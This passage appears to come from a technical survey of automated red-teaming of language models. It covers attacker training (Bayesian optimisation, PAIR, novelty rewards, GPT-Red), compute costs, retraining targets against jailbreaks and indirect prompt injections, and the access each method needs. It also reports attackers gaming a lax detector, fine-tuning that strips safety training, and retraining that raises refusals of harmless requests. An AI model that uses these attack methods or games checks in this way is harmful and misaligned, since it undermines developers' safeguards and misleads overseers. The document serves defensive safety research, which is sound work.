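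Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

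Underestimating the risk makes a model look safer than it is. The main method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

These results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later prompt did, the method predicted that later success in 75% of cases.

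The method reduces the number of prompts more than the number of answers. A test set of 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each still requires 100,000 answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate such small probabilities with less sampling. It uses the model's internal activity to identify partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and regularly shifts sampling towards them.

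Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude instead of three, and they report that errors grow as the deployment gets larger. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. If attackers adapt to the model or customers use it in new ways, that assumption fails, and so does the rule of three. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this area of research as still in its infancy.

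Forecasts can also help a tester choose between many cheap prompts and fewer, better ones. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as attackers, assuming that a Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much. Using the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget gave the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the option that won more often would have done so in 54%. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were individually better, but the worst of ten times as many Haiku prompts was more dangerous than the worst of Sonnet's.

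### Choosing each prompt from earlier results

An attacker that learns from each reply can need far fewer prompts than one that samples them independently. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, start from a large pool of candidate prompts and use the results so far to decide which to try next. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the judge's score for each untested prompt, together with how uncertain that prediction is. The program then picks the prompts with the highest expected improvement:

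E[max(L(u) − L⁺, 0)]

Here L(u) is the predicted score of prompt u minus a penalty for sharing wording with earlier successes, and L⁺ is a reference value based on the best result so far. A prompt can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because its outcome is very uncertain. After each batch of tests, the program updates the prediction model and chooses more prompts. In a second version, the program also replaces a few words in the chosen prompts.

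The table shows results for 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot. One pool contained a million prompts written by a language model, and the other contained 63,000 lines from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The success rates are per attempt.

| Method | Success rate, machine-written pool | Prompts per failure, machine-written pool | Success rate, human-written pool |
|---|---|---|---|
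| Random choice | 0.8% | 125 | 25.2% |
| Most offensive prompts first | 7.8% | 13 | 57.2% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on failures | 12.0% | 8 | 52.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation, choosing only | 10.3% | 10 | 50.2% |
| Bayesian optimisation, choosing and editing | 39.1% | 2.6 | 65.2% |

The search helped most where failures were rare. It reduced the prompts needed per failure from 125 to fewer than three in the machine-written pool, but only from four to about 1.5 in the human-written one. The fine-tuned attacker also takes more prompts than it appears to, because it first needed the target's answers to the entire pool. Lee and colleagues' successful prompts were slightly more varied in wording than randomly chosen ones, so the search did not just find near-duplicates.

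The method relies on a judge that gives graded scores, because the program uses almost-offensive replies to choose where to search next. If every reply scores the same until the first offensive one, the program has little to learn from. The failure rate from such a search doesn't measure how often real users would see failures, because the program picked prompts it predicted would fail. The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests for the same reason.

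An attacker can learn from the text of a reply as well as its score. PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each answer, was an early example. Chao and colleagues highlighted how few prompts it needs in the title of their 2023 paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

In their work on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues compared sequential and independent attempts. The attacker was an untrained helpful-only model, not GPT-Red, and it tried to make a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction. It made either N independent attempts or N attempts in a row, seeing the result of each before writing the next. They measured the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Both conditions improved with more attempts, but the sequential attacker did better for the same number, and its lead grew as the number increased. They show the gap in a graph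 but don't state its size.

Part of the advantage is that a failed attempt can rule out many others. GPT-Red once found a defender's four-digit PIN by dividing the possibilities into groups with each query. Halving the possibilities each time would find one PIN among 10,000 in at most 14 queries, whereas trying PINs one at a time would take about 5,000 guesses on average.

Training improves this skill further. GPT-Red, which was trained from GPT-5.5, succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries to the defender. It also tended to make more queries. On ten data-theft scenarios in which attackers could apply what they had learned from earlier ones, the two models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

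### Many failures or many kinds of failure

These counts don't distinguish between kinds of failure. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to find different kinds, and an attacker with a higher success rate can need more prompts to find some of them. Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds on 3.7% of prompts, and 1% of the failures it finds are of a certain kind. It will find that kind about once in 2,700 prompts. If training raises the success rate to 42% but reduces that kind to 0.01% of failures, the attacker will find it only about once in 24,000 prompts.

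A tester can estimate the chance that the next failure an attacker finds will be of a new kind. The tester sorts the failures found so far into kinds, then divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the total number of failures. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If 20 kinds appeared only once among 500 failures, the chance is about 4%. The estimate applies only to prompts from the same unchanged attacker, and a low value may just mean that the attacker has collapsed into repeating similar prompts.

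### Rewarding novelty

To keep an attacker from collapsing during training, developers can reward it for writing something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, extend the usual reinforcement learning objective to

maximise E[r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₀ · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)]

The first two terms are the judge's score and the penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The third is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker π for being less predictable. The last two are novelty rewards. B₁ is the negative of Self-BLEU, so it falls when an attack shares word sequences with earlier ones. B₂ does the same for meaning:

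B₂(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

The sum runs over every earlier attack x′, and φ converts a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Both rewards fall as an attacker repeats itself, so training favors attacks that differ from earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. The novelty rewards produced more varied and more successful attacks against two models trained to follow instructions, probably because the attacker explored more widely. Neither a higher sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, nor a different KL penalty gave the same combination of success and variety. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. Adding randomness apparently isn't enough without comparing new attacks with earlier ones.

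The small attacker also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a Meta model with extensive safety training that had scored 0% on a standard toxicity test. That count depends heavily on which replies the judge labels toxic. The examples in the paper's main text are harmless questions with odd or dismissive answers, such as a claim that college football isn't a real sport.

*PISmith* (2026), a method for testing defences against prompt injection, drops the KL penalty altogether. Its argument rests on splitting the penalty into two parts:

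KL(π ‖ π₀) = −H(π) + H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the attacker's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the attacker writes what the starting model would write. Minimising the penalty therefore encourages variety but also pulls the attacker back towards the starting model, which is poor at attacking. *PISmith* encourages variety without this pull by rewarding entropy directly. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that an entropy reward may not be enough to cover many kinds of attack, although they tested it on much weaker targets.

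*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from past ones increases variety at first but works less well as training continues. One possible reason is that the formula for B₂ sums one term for each past attack. After 10,000 attacks, paraphrasing one of them changes only one of 10,000 terms, so a near copy can still count as novel if it differs from most of the others.

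### Choosing the goals first

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits red-teaming into two stages. First, a language model writes a large and varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the answer urges the user to exercise daily. Then an attacker is trained with reinforcement learning to achieve whichever goal it receives. The variety comes mainly from the list, which is easy to produce because the goals don't have to work as attacks.

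The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_success is the judge's score, and R_example is higher when the attack stays close to a sample attack written for that goal. R_length penalises long attacks, because padding is an easy way to look different. Multiplying the terms means that the attacker can't make up for neglecting one by excelling at another. R_example applies only to the first attempt, and R_diversity only to later ones:

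R_diversity = 1 − max sim(φ(new attack), φ(earlier attack))

Taking the maximum compares each attack with the most similar earlier attack, so a near copy loses most of this reward, unlike with the sum that Hong and colleagues use. The comparison covers only earlier attempts at the same goal. In the full version, the program also removes the part of φ that reflects the goal, so the attacker has to change its style or tactics, not just the topic.

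Beutel and colleagues tested jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, using attacker models that were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. A reply counted as a failure if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it. The success rates are per attempt, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs.

| Method | Success rate | Overall variety (higher is more varied) | Variety of style |
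|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and sample attacks, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with several attempts and a diversity reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the diversity reward for style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

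The two-stage method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often than those from ordinary reinforcement learning but were much more varied. Results with the novelty rewards were unstable, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points between runs, and Beutel and colleagues found the resulting attacks fairly uniform when they read them.

But when the judge checked whether an attack had achieved its assigned goal, the success rate fell to 15% for the version with one attempt at a time and 3% for the two versions with several. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier and ignore the goal. The full method needed fewer than two prompts per flagged reply but more than 30 per achieved goal.

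The method worked better for prompt injections, which were judged only by the goal-specific question. The success rate rose from 2% without training to 35% with the full method, while overall variety fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. Most of the goals here were harmless, such as making the model include a certain phrase or answer in a certain style.

### Whether newer attackers find more strategies

Later work has concentrated on whether attacks that look different use different strategies. *CoFiBreak* (2026) shows that distances between embeddings (the lists of numbers that φ produces) don't separate an attack's method from its harmful aim. It rewards an attacker for covering more strategies from a fixed list, and for varying the content in ways that don't depend on the aim. The resulting attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 98.8% of the requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests,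 and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best competing method. New strategies can't be added to the list during training, so the count leaves out any that aren't already on it.

*PIPETTE* (2026) found a similar problem in prompt injection. The attackers it studied could satisfy their diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of a separate set of attacks stopped growing during training. *PIPETTE* therefore keeps a summary of the strategies already used and updates it during training, so repeating a known strategy earns a lower reward. If the summary stayed fixed, the attacker could learn to score well against it without exploring further.

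Greater variety can also help an attacker succeed at tasks it hasn't trained on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that rewarding the attacker for differing from a set of reference attacks slightly reduced its success on the kinds of task used in training but increased it on other kinds, at least when training did not collapse.

Training the defender at the same time doesn't seem to stop attacks from narrowing either. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the narrowing, but by the 24th iteration the attackers were about equally narrow with or without the updates. This fits OpenAI's early experience, in which the attacker still often collapsed when trained against a single learning defender.

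## What it costs to train the attacker and retrain the target

A trained attacker usually needs fewer prompts to find each failure than an untrained one, but the developer has to pay to train it. Retraining the target to fix those failures is a separate cost. Attacks that used to work may stop working once the target is retrained, so the developer may have to pay for both kinds of training again with each new version.

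### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Memory determines how much hardware a developer needs before training can start. Most developers train language models with Adam or a close variant, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for every parameter. In a common setup, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
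| More precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

Fully training a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB. A frozen model needs only the working copy of its weights, which takes 14 GB. The next table compares three ways to train both roles, assuming each LoRA adapter has 40 million parameters.

| Setup | Memory |
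|---|---|
| One model in both roles, fully trained | 112 GB |
| Separate attacker and defender, both fully trained | 224 GB |
| One frozen model with two adapters | about 15.3 GB |

These totals leave out the memory needed to run the judge, generate text, and store activations, which are the intermediate results of training. Full training usually also needs another 14 GB for a frozen copy of the starting model, which is used to calculate the penalty for moving too far from it. With adapters, the developer can avoid storing this copy by switching the adapters off to get the starting model back.

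A large data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's A100 has up to 80 GB of memory. Training with adapters fits on one such GPU, while full training needs at least two for a single model and three for a pair.

Adapters save much less time than memory. For each token, training takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. About half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights. Freezing the base model avoids most of that work, which cuts the computation for each update by about a third. It doesn't speed up generating the attacks and replies, which can take up much of a reinforcement learning run.

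Training separate attacker and target models mainly takes more memory than training one model for both roles. A developer can reduce the extra memory by training the models in turn and moving the idle one off the GPUs. Liu and colleagues, whose Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, mention greater computation as a drawback of separate models, but two models don't need twice the computation because each trains only on the texts written in its own role.

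### GPU-hours and training steps

Two of the projects described earlier disclose enough to estimate their total GPU time, and OpenAI gives a rough comparison for GPT-Red.

| Project | What it trained | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles, with 8 billion parameters in the main experiments | 4 A100s and 4 L40s for 10 to 15 hours; 300 steps | 80 to 120 |
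| NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker | An 8-billion-parameter attacker | 16 H100s for about 15 hours per pass through the data; about 280 steps per pass | about 240 per pass |
| GPT-Red | An attacker that started as GPT-5.5, and its defenders | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The figures for NVIDIA's attacker come from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. The best version of the attacker made three passes, which took about 720 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost around $2,200. The GPU-hours in the table are not directly comparable, because an H100 is much faster than an A100 or an L40.

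In both smaller projects, half the GPUs ran the judge and did no training. Using a simple program to check replies instead would free most of those GPUs, but it only works for failures a program can recognise.

Liu and colleagues compare the results of self-play and training on fixed attacks in detail, but they give a single time range for all their experiments, including those that trained only one role. Readers therefore can't tell how much longer self-play takes than training on fixed attacks.

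The research also takes more computing power than one successful run. Liu and colleagues averaged their main training results over eight runs, which would take 640 to 960 GPU-hours per method at the rate above. The NVIDIA researchers had enough computing power for only one run of each setting, so some of the differences they report may be due to chance. When they added a reward for variety to their best setup, training collapsed, and they didn't have the computing power to find out why.

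### How scale changes the cost

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) studied how robustness changes with model size and computing power. Most of their tasks were text classification, not conversation. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but training them still took more computation overall because each example required more.

More computing power also steadily improved the attacks, even against models that had trained on attacks. For every model in the study, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. The trend across model sizes suggested that defenders could eventually gain more, but this extrapolates from models much smaller than today's best.

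Training a model to resist attacks can take less computation if the attacks aren't written as text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues used gradients to change these numbers until the model misbehaved, then trained the model to resist. This takes a few gradient steps per example, whereas gradient-based searches for hostile text may have to test thousands of candidates.

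The resulting models, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, were also more robust to attacks written as text, including PAIR. However, the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any real words, so a developer can't read the attacks or replay them on another model. The method was also developed to counter the jailbreaks of its time, and success against those is little evidence of how well an agent would resist a malicious web page.

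OpenAI used far more computation to train GPT-Red, which attacks in text. Wallace and colleagues report that the training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest published safety run of its kind. If OpenAI used GPT-Red for only one release, training it would roughly double the computation spent on reinforcement learning for that release. Total training computation would rise by a smaller proportion, because it also includes the initial training on large amounts of text.

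GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and OpenAI ran a separate search for jailbreaks. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, apparently measured in A100 equivalents, for an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. That is the same as running 80 A100s for a year. If one H100 counts as three A100s, the search used more than 300 times as much compute as NVIDIA's researchers used for their best attacker.

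### What retraining achieved

Developers were training models on machine-written attacks well before GPT-Red. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used about 140,000 prompts written by a language model and 42,000 written by people. The model answered these prompts, criticised its own answers against a list of principles and rewrote them, and the researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. The set of prompts didn't change, so Anthropic paid to produce it only once.

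In each round of MART, which uses a separate attacker and target, Ge and colleagues (2023) trained the attacker on prompts that had drawn unsafe replies and the target on safe replies to those prompts. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7%. The target had started with little safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind applied this kind of training to a production model, using automated attacks to test Gemini and then to train it. The attacks hid instructions in content such as emails to make the model leak a user's private information. Training on them made Gemini more robust without a noticeable loss of ability, but did not make it immune.

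They also found that more capable models were not automatically more secure, so a developer can't count on the next model to fix the problem. Some defences that worked against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacker adapted to them, so a cheap test with old attacks can be misleading. Wallace and colleagues group the Gemini work with earlier projects that either used an untrained attacker or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments.

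OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, alongside ordinary tasks. To test whether the robustness carried over to new attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out all tasks in which an agent writes code, and one dataset from each broad area, such as web search.

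The table shows the main results. Indirect prompt injections are hidden in content the model reads, while direct ones are in a lower-priority message. Success rates are per attempt.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% of attacks on every test and up to 89% on the best |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Less than 4% succeeded |
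| Human-written attacks from the same competition | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, only 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

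GPT-5.6 did worst on held-out attacks, and these results are the most informative because it had not trained on the attacks or the kinds of task involved. A model that resists 99.95% of one attacker's direct injections may still fail on a large share of the strongest attacks or in an unfamiliar setting. Some of the failures may be errors in the tests, though, and Wallace and colleagues warn that such errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

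A success rate of just under 4% per attempt is also less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But the test left out the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its models in real products, so an outsider would probably do worse.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to resist prompt injections, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker, and GPT-5.6 differs from it in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues don't report a comparison with a second GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, which would test the effect directly. The best evidence that the attacks mattered is the large gain on attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, because an early version of GPT-Red discovered that technique and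 OpenAI could then train against it.

### The cost in refusals and lost ability

A retrained model may resist more attacks partly because it has become less helpful in general. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this and says its normal abilities were unaffected and the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. The announcement gives no over-refusal figures, so outsiders can't judge how large a change the tests could have detected.

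Liu and colleagues do give figures for Self-RedTeam. The table shows results before and after self-play with conversation examples mixed in. The harmless requests are written to look harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests answered, before | After | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% | 97.6% | 35.0% | 35.8% |
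| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 98.0% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 90.8% | 24.7% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal removed | 99.2% | 80.6% | 19.2% | 16.3% |

After retraining, the share of harmless requests answered fell slightly for the Qwen models and much more for both versions of Llama. The Llama version without refusal behaviour had the largest drop, possibly because it had to learn to refuse from scratch. The harmless requests were disguised to look suspicious, so ordinary users would notice a difference less often than these results suggest. But on the 250 plainer XSTest questions that only sound dangerous, the share this Llama version answered still fell from 98.8% to 92.0%.

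For the Llama model without refusal behaviour, self-play led to far fewer harmful replies than the cheaper training on fixed attacks when both included conversation examples. But the model trained on fixed attacks answered 89.4% of the disguised harmless requests, almost nine percentage points more than the self-play model.

Training also lowered this model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, from 73.8% to 59.2%. When Liu and colleagues left out the conversation examples, its replies on AlpacaEval 2 became about a quarter as long. Its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

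### Reusing an attacker for new goals

GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 only 0.05% of the time. This is a good sign for GPT-5.6's robustness, but it leaves few successful attacks to use in training the next model. OpenAI therefore expects to keep training stronger attackers.

Testers keep thinking of new kinds of failure, which is another reason to retrain an attacker. NVIDIA's *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* aims to train an attacker that can take any goal described in words, including goals it never trained on. The researchers took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The 15 training goals were mostly forms of offensive language. The new goals mostly concerned code, such as getting the target to write malware or to import software packages that don't exist.

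For each goal, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker received one example and one disguise at a time and wrote an attack that combined them. In the best setup, a successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed one 0, and an answer in the wrong format −0.2. Preparing a new goal takes only a few calls to the larger model and no further training.

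The researchers measured success per attempt against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On the training goals, the version that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the same model without training. On new goals, the trained version succeeded 29.4% of the time and the untrained model 20.9%. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, reached 37.8% on new goals, but a tester would not have chosen it from the validation results, which covered only the training goals.

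Training therefore helped much less with new goals than with training goals, although the two success rates are not strictly comparable. A language model judged the attacks on training goals, while garak's detectors, which are mostly simple programs, judged the attacks on new ones. The malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code, and it missed some programming languages. For some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the larger model had left an essential detail out of the examples it wrote. For instance, one detector checked for an image link, but the instructions didn't clearly ask for an image.

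Training the attacker for three passes through the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier. The last two passes took about 480 of the 720 GPU-hours and may have made the attacker less general.

Training a separate attacker for each goal would cost more and may not work better. In the researchers' early experiments with single goals, the attackers often found shortcuts. One learned to ask for a script "for security purposes" because the detector counted any code as malware. The attackers trained on many goals wrote more detailed attacks and rarely took such shortcuts.

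Whether training pays off depends on how many failures the tester needs. Let C be the cost of training, c the cost of one attempt, and p₀ and p₁ the success rates before and after training. The training pays for itself after

N = C / [c · (1/p₀ − 1/p₁)]

failures. On the new goals, going from 20.9% to 29.4% saves about 1.4 attempts per failure. If training costs $2,200 and each attempt costs an assumed $0.002, the tester would need to find almost 800,000 failures to break even. Against a harder target, where training raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1%, it saves 900 attempts per failure and pays for itself after about 1,200. The formula treats all failures as equally valuable, so it underrates a trained attacker that finds kinds of failure an untrained one would never find.

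The NVIDIA experiments also kept every target fixed. The researchers leave the question of whether a target can learn from these attacks to future work, and they don't test how well the attacker would do against a target that had learned from them. The attacker may still need retraining for a new target, even if it doesn't need it for a new goal.

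## What access to the model is needed

In most of the methods described so far, the tester doesn't need the target's weights and only has to send it inputs and read its outputs. At most, the tester also needs the weights of the attacker, which change when it is retrained for a new target.

### What each operation requires

The table shows the least access each operation requires. Even when the attacker and target start from the same weights, a tester may have different access to each copy.

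| What the tester does | Access to the attacker | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a model to attack itself in a fresh conversation | Queries | Queries |
| Uses earlier results to improve the next attack | Queries | Queries |
| Attacks with a version that doesn't refuse | Queries to a helpful-only model | Queries |
| Fine-tunes a copy of the target on attacks that worked | Fine-tuning on chosen examples | Queries |
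| Trains a copy by reinforcement learning against a fixed target | Weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts rewards | Queries, usually many |
| Measures how close a failed attack came to working | Queries | Token probabilities |
| Uses gradients to search for hostile text | No attacker model needed | Full parameter access |
| Trains attacker and defender together | Full parameter access | Full parameter access |

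Reinforcement learning can train an attacker without the target's weights because of how the update works. If p is the attacker's distribution over inputs, training follows the gradient

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log p(x) ]

where ∇ is taken over the attacker's weights. The term ∇log p(x) depends only on the attacker. The target affects the update only through its answer y, which the judge converts into the score r(x, y). The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't involve the target either.

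NVIDIA's researchers used one copy of Qwen3-8B to write attacks on another. They changed the weights of the attacking copy but used only the answers of the copy it attacked.

Fine-tuning doesn't always require the weights either. Some companies train a model on a customer's examples and let the customer query the result, while keeping the weights on their own servers. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 as an example. A service that accepts only examples is enough to fine-tune an attacker on its past successes, but reinforcement learning requires one that also accepts a score for each output.

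Joint training usually needs full access to both models. MART, which trains its attacker and target in separate rounds on selected examples, could in principle run through a fine-tuning service. Self-RedTeam could not easily do so, because it combines the rewards for both roles in one update. In either case, an outsider would improve only a private copy, since only the developer can change the model that the public uses.

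### Attackers that don't refuse

The attacker model DeepMind used in 2022 had no refusal training, so it didn't refuse to write attacks. A released model today may refuse. Developers can avoid this by using a helpful-only version of the model as the attacker and the guarded version as the target. Wallace and colleagues did this in their smaller experiments, and the researchers who forecast rare failures used a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their prompts.

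When a helpful-only version attacks the released model, the attacker and target are closely related but not identical. This difference probably matters little, since the evidence on self-prediction suggests that similarity to the target matters more than identity. But the tester has to keep track of which model is the target. If the helpful-only version is also the target, its failures show what the model can do without refusal training, but little about whether the released model would refuse.

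Outsiders have fewer ways to get such an attacker. With public weights, they can remove the refusal behaviour themselves or use a version with it already removed, as AdvGame did with Llama. Casper and colleagues also cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A fine-tuning service can therefore give customers something close to a helpful-only model, so providers have good reason to check what customers upload.

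A helpful-only version isn't always necessary, even if the original model sometimes refuses. In NVIDIA's work, Qwen3-8B wrote many successful attacks without further training, and some agents rarely refused to attack themselves. Reinforcement learning can also reduce refusals, as long as the model complies often enough to earn some reward.

### What probabilities, reasoning and gradients add

With query access, the tester learns whether an attack worked. Token probabilities also show how close it came. Suppose a new wording raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. A tester who samples 100 answers to each wording will almost certainly see no failures in either case and conclude that the change made no difference. With token probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly:

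log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the answer's t-th token, and the sum runs over all its tokens. In this example the total rises by about 4.6, so the tester can see that the new wording helped. This total is most useful against a robust target, which seldom fails outright.

As in the forecasting experiments, the calculation covers only one wording of the harmful answer. It also requires the probabilities of tokens the tester chooses. A service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens will often leave out those in the harmful answer, because a well-trained target assigns them low probability.

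Reasoning traces can show whether the target noticed an attack, misunderstood it or never reached it. Removing the reasoning made one target noticeably worse at diagnosing failed attacks on itself. Developers often withhold these traces from customers.

Full parameter access adds gradients, which estimate the effect of many changes at once. A string of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows about two million single-token changes. Testing them all would take one query per change, while one gradient calculation gives a rough estimate for all of them. The estimates are rough because text changes in whole tokens, so the search still has to test the most promising candidates.

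### The advantage of working inside the company

Perez and colleagues argued in 2022 that a company's own red team has four advantages over hostile outsiders. It can run as many tests as its computing budget allows, whereas providers limit how fast outsiders can send queries. It has access to the weights, gradients and training data. It knows things the company keeps private, such as biases in the training data, and can design tests around them. Finally, it can find failures and fix them before anyone outside sees the model.

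They counted using the target model to attack itself as part of the access advantage. They thought outsiders could not easily do this because outsiders lacked access to the model and faced rate limits.

They thought outsiders had three advantages of their own. An outsider needs only one attack that works, while the company has to defend against all of them. Outsiders may look for a kind of harm the company never considered. For example, a classifier built to detect hate speech won't detect misinformation. Outsiders can also reuse attacks that worked on other models.

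The claim about self-attack is now the most outdated. Companies sell query access to very capable models, and anyone with that access can ask a model to attack a copy of itself. Rate limits would still make it hard to collect half a million answers, but they matter less to an attacker that adapts after each answer and needs far fewer.

The rest of the argument is stronger, although the 2022 experiment used only part of the advantage. The researchers used the training data to check for leaks, but they did not use gradients. Earlier gradient searches had mostly produced meaningless strings, and the researchers wanted questions a real user might ask. They encouraged others to develop methods that use the weights to produce realistic text.

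### The case that queries are not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. The paper covers audits in general, but much of it concerns the search for failures. They describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones, since an attacker without access to gradients has to estimate them from many queries.

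An auditor with the weights can also attack the model's internal activity instead of changing its input. Some failures, such as those caused by a hidden trigger, are hard to find by varying the text but may be easier to provoke this way. Withstanding these attacks is stronger evidence of safety than withstanding hostile text alone. The auditor can also test the model by fine-tuning it, which can bring out harmful knowledge that safety training has only suppressed.

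More importantly, queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with query access can only collect answers and look for signs of it. An auditor who can read the model's internal activity could train a classifier on it to detect whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics.

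They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors who know what the company has already tested can look for problems in other areas.

In the AdvGame results, GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded against the trained models roughly three times as often as PAIR, which needs only queries. A tester with only query access could have greatly overestimated how robust these models were.

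Outsiders can't run GCG directly on a model whose weights are private. The weakness is therefore more serious if the model's weights are public or if attacks found on one model also work on another.

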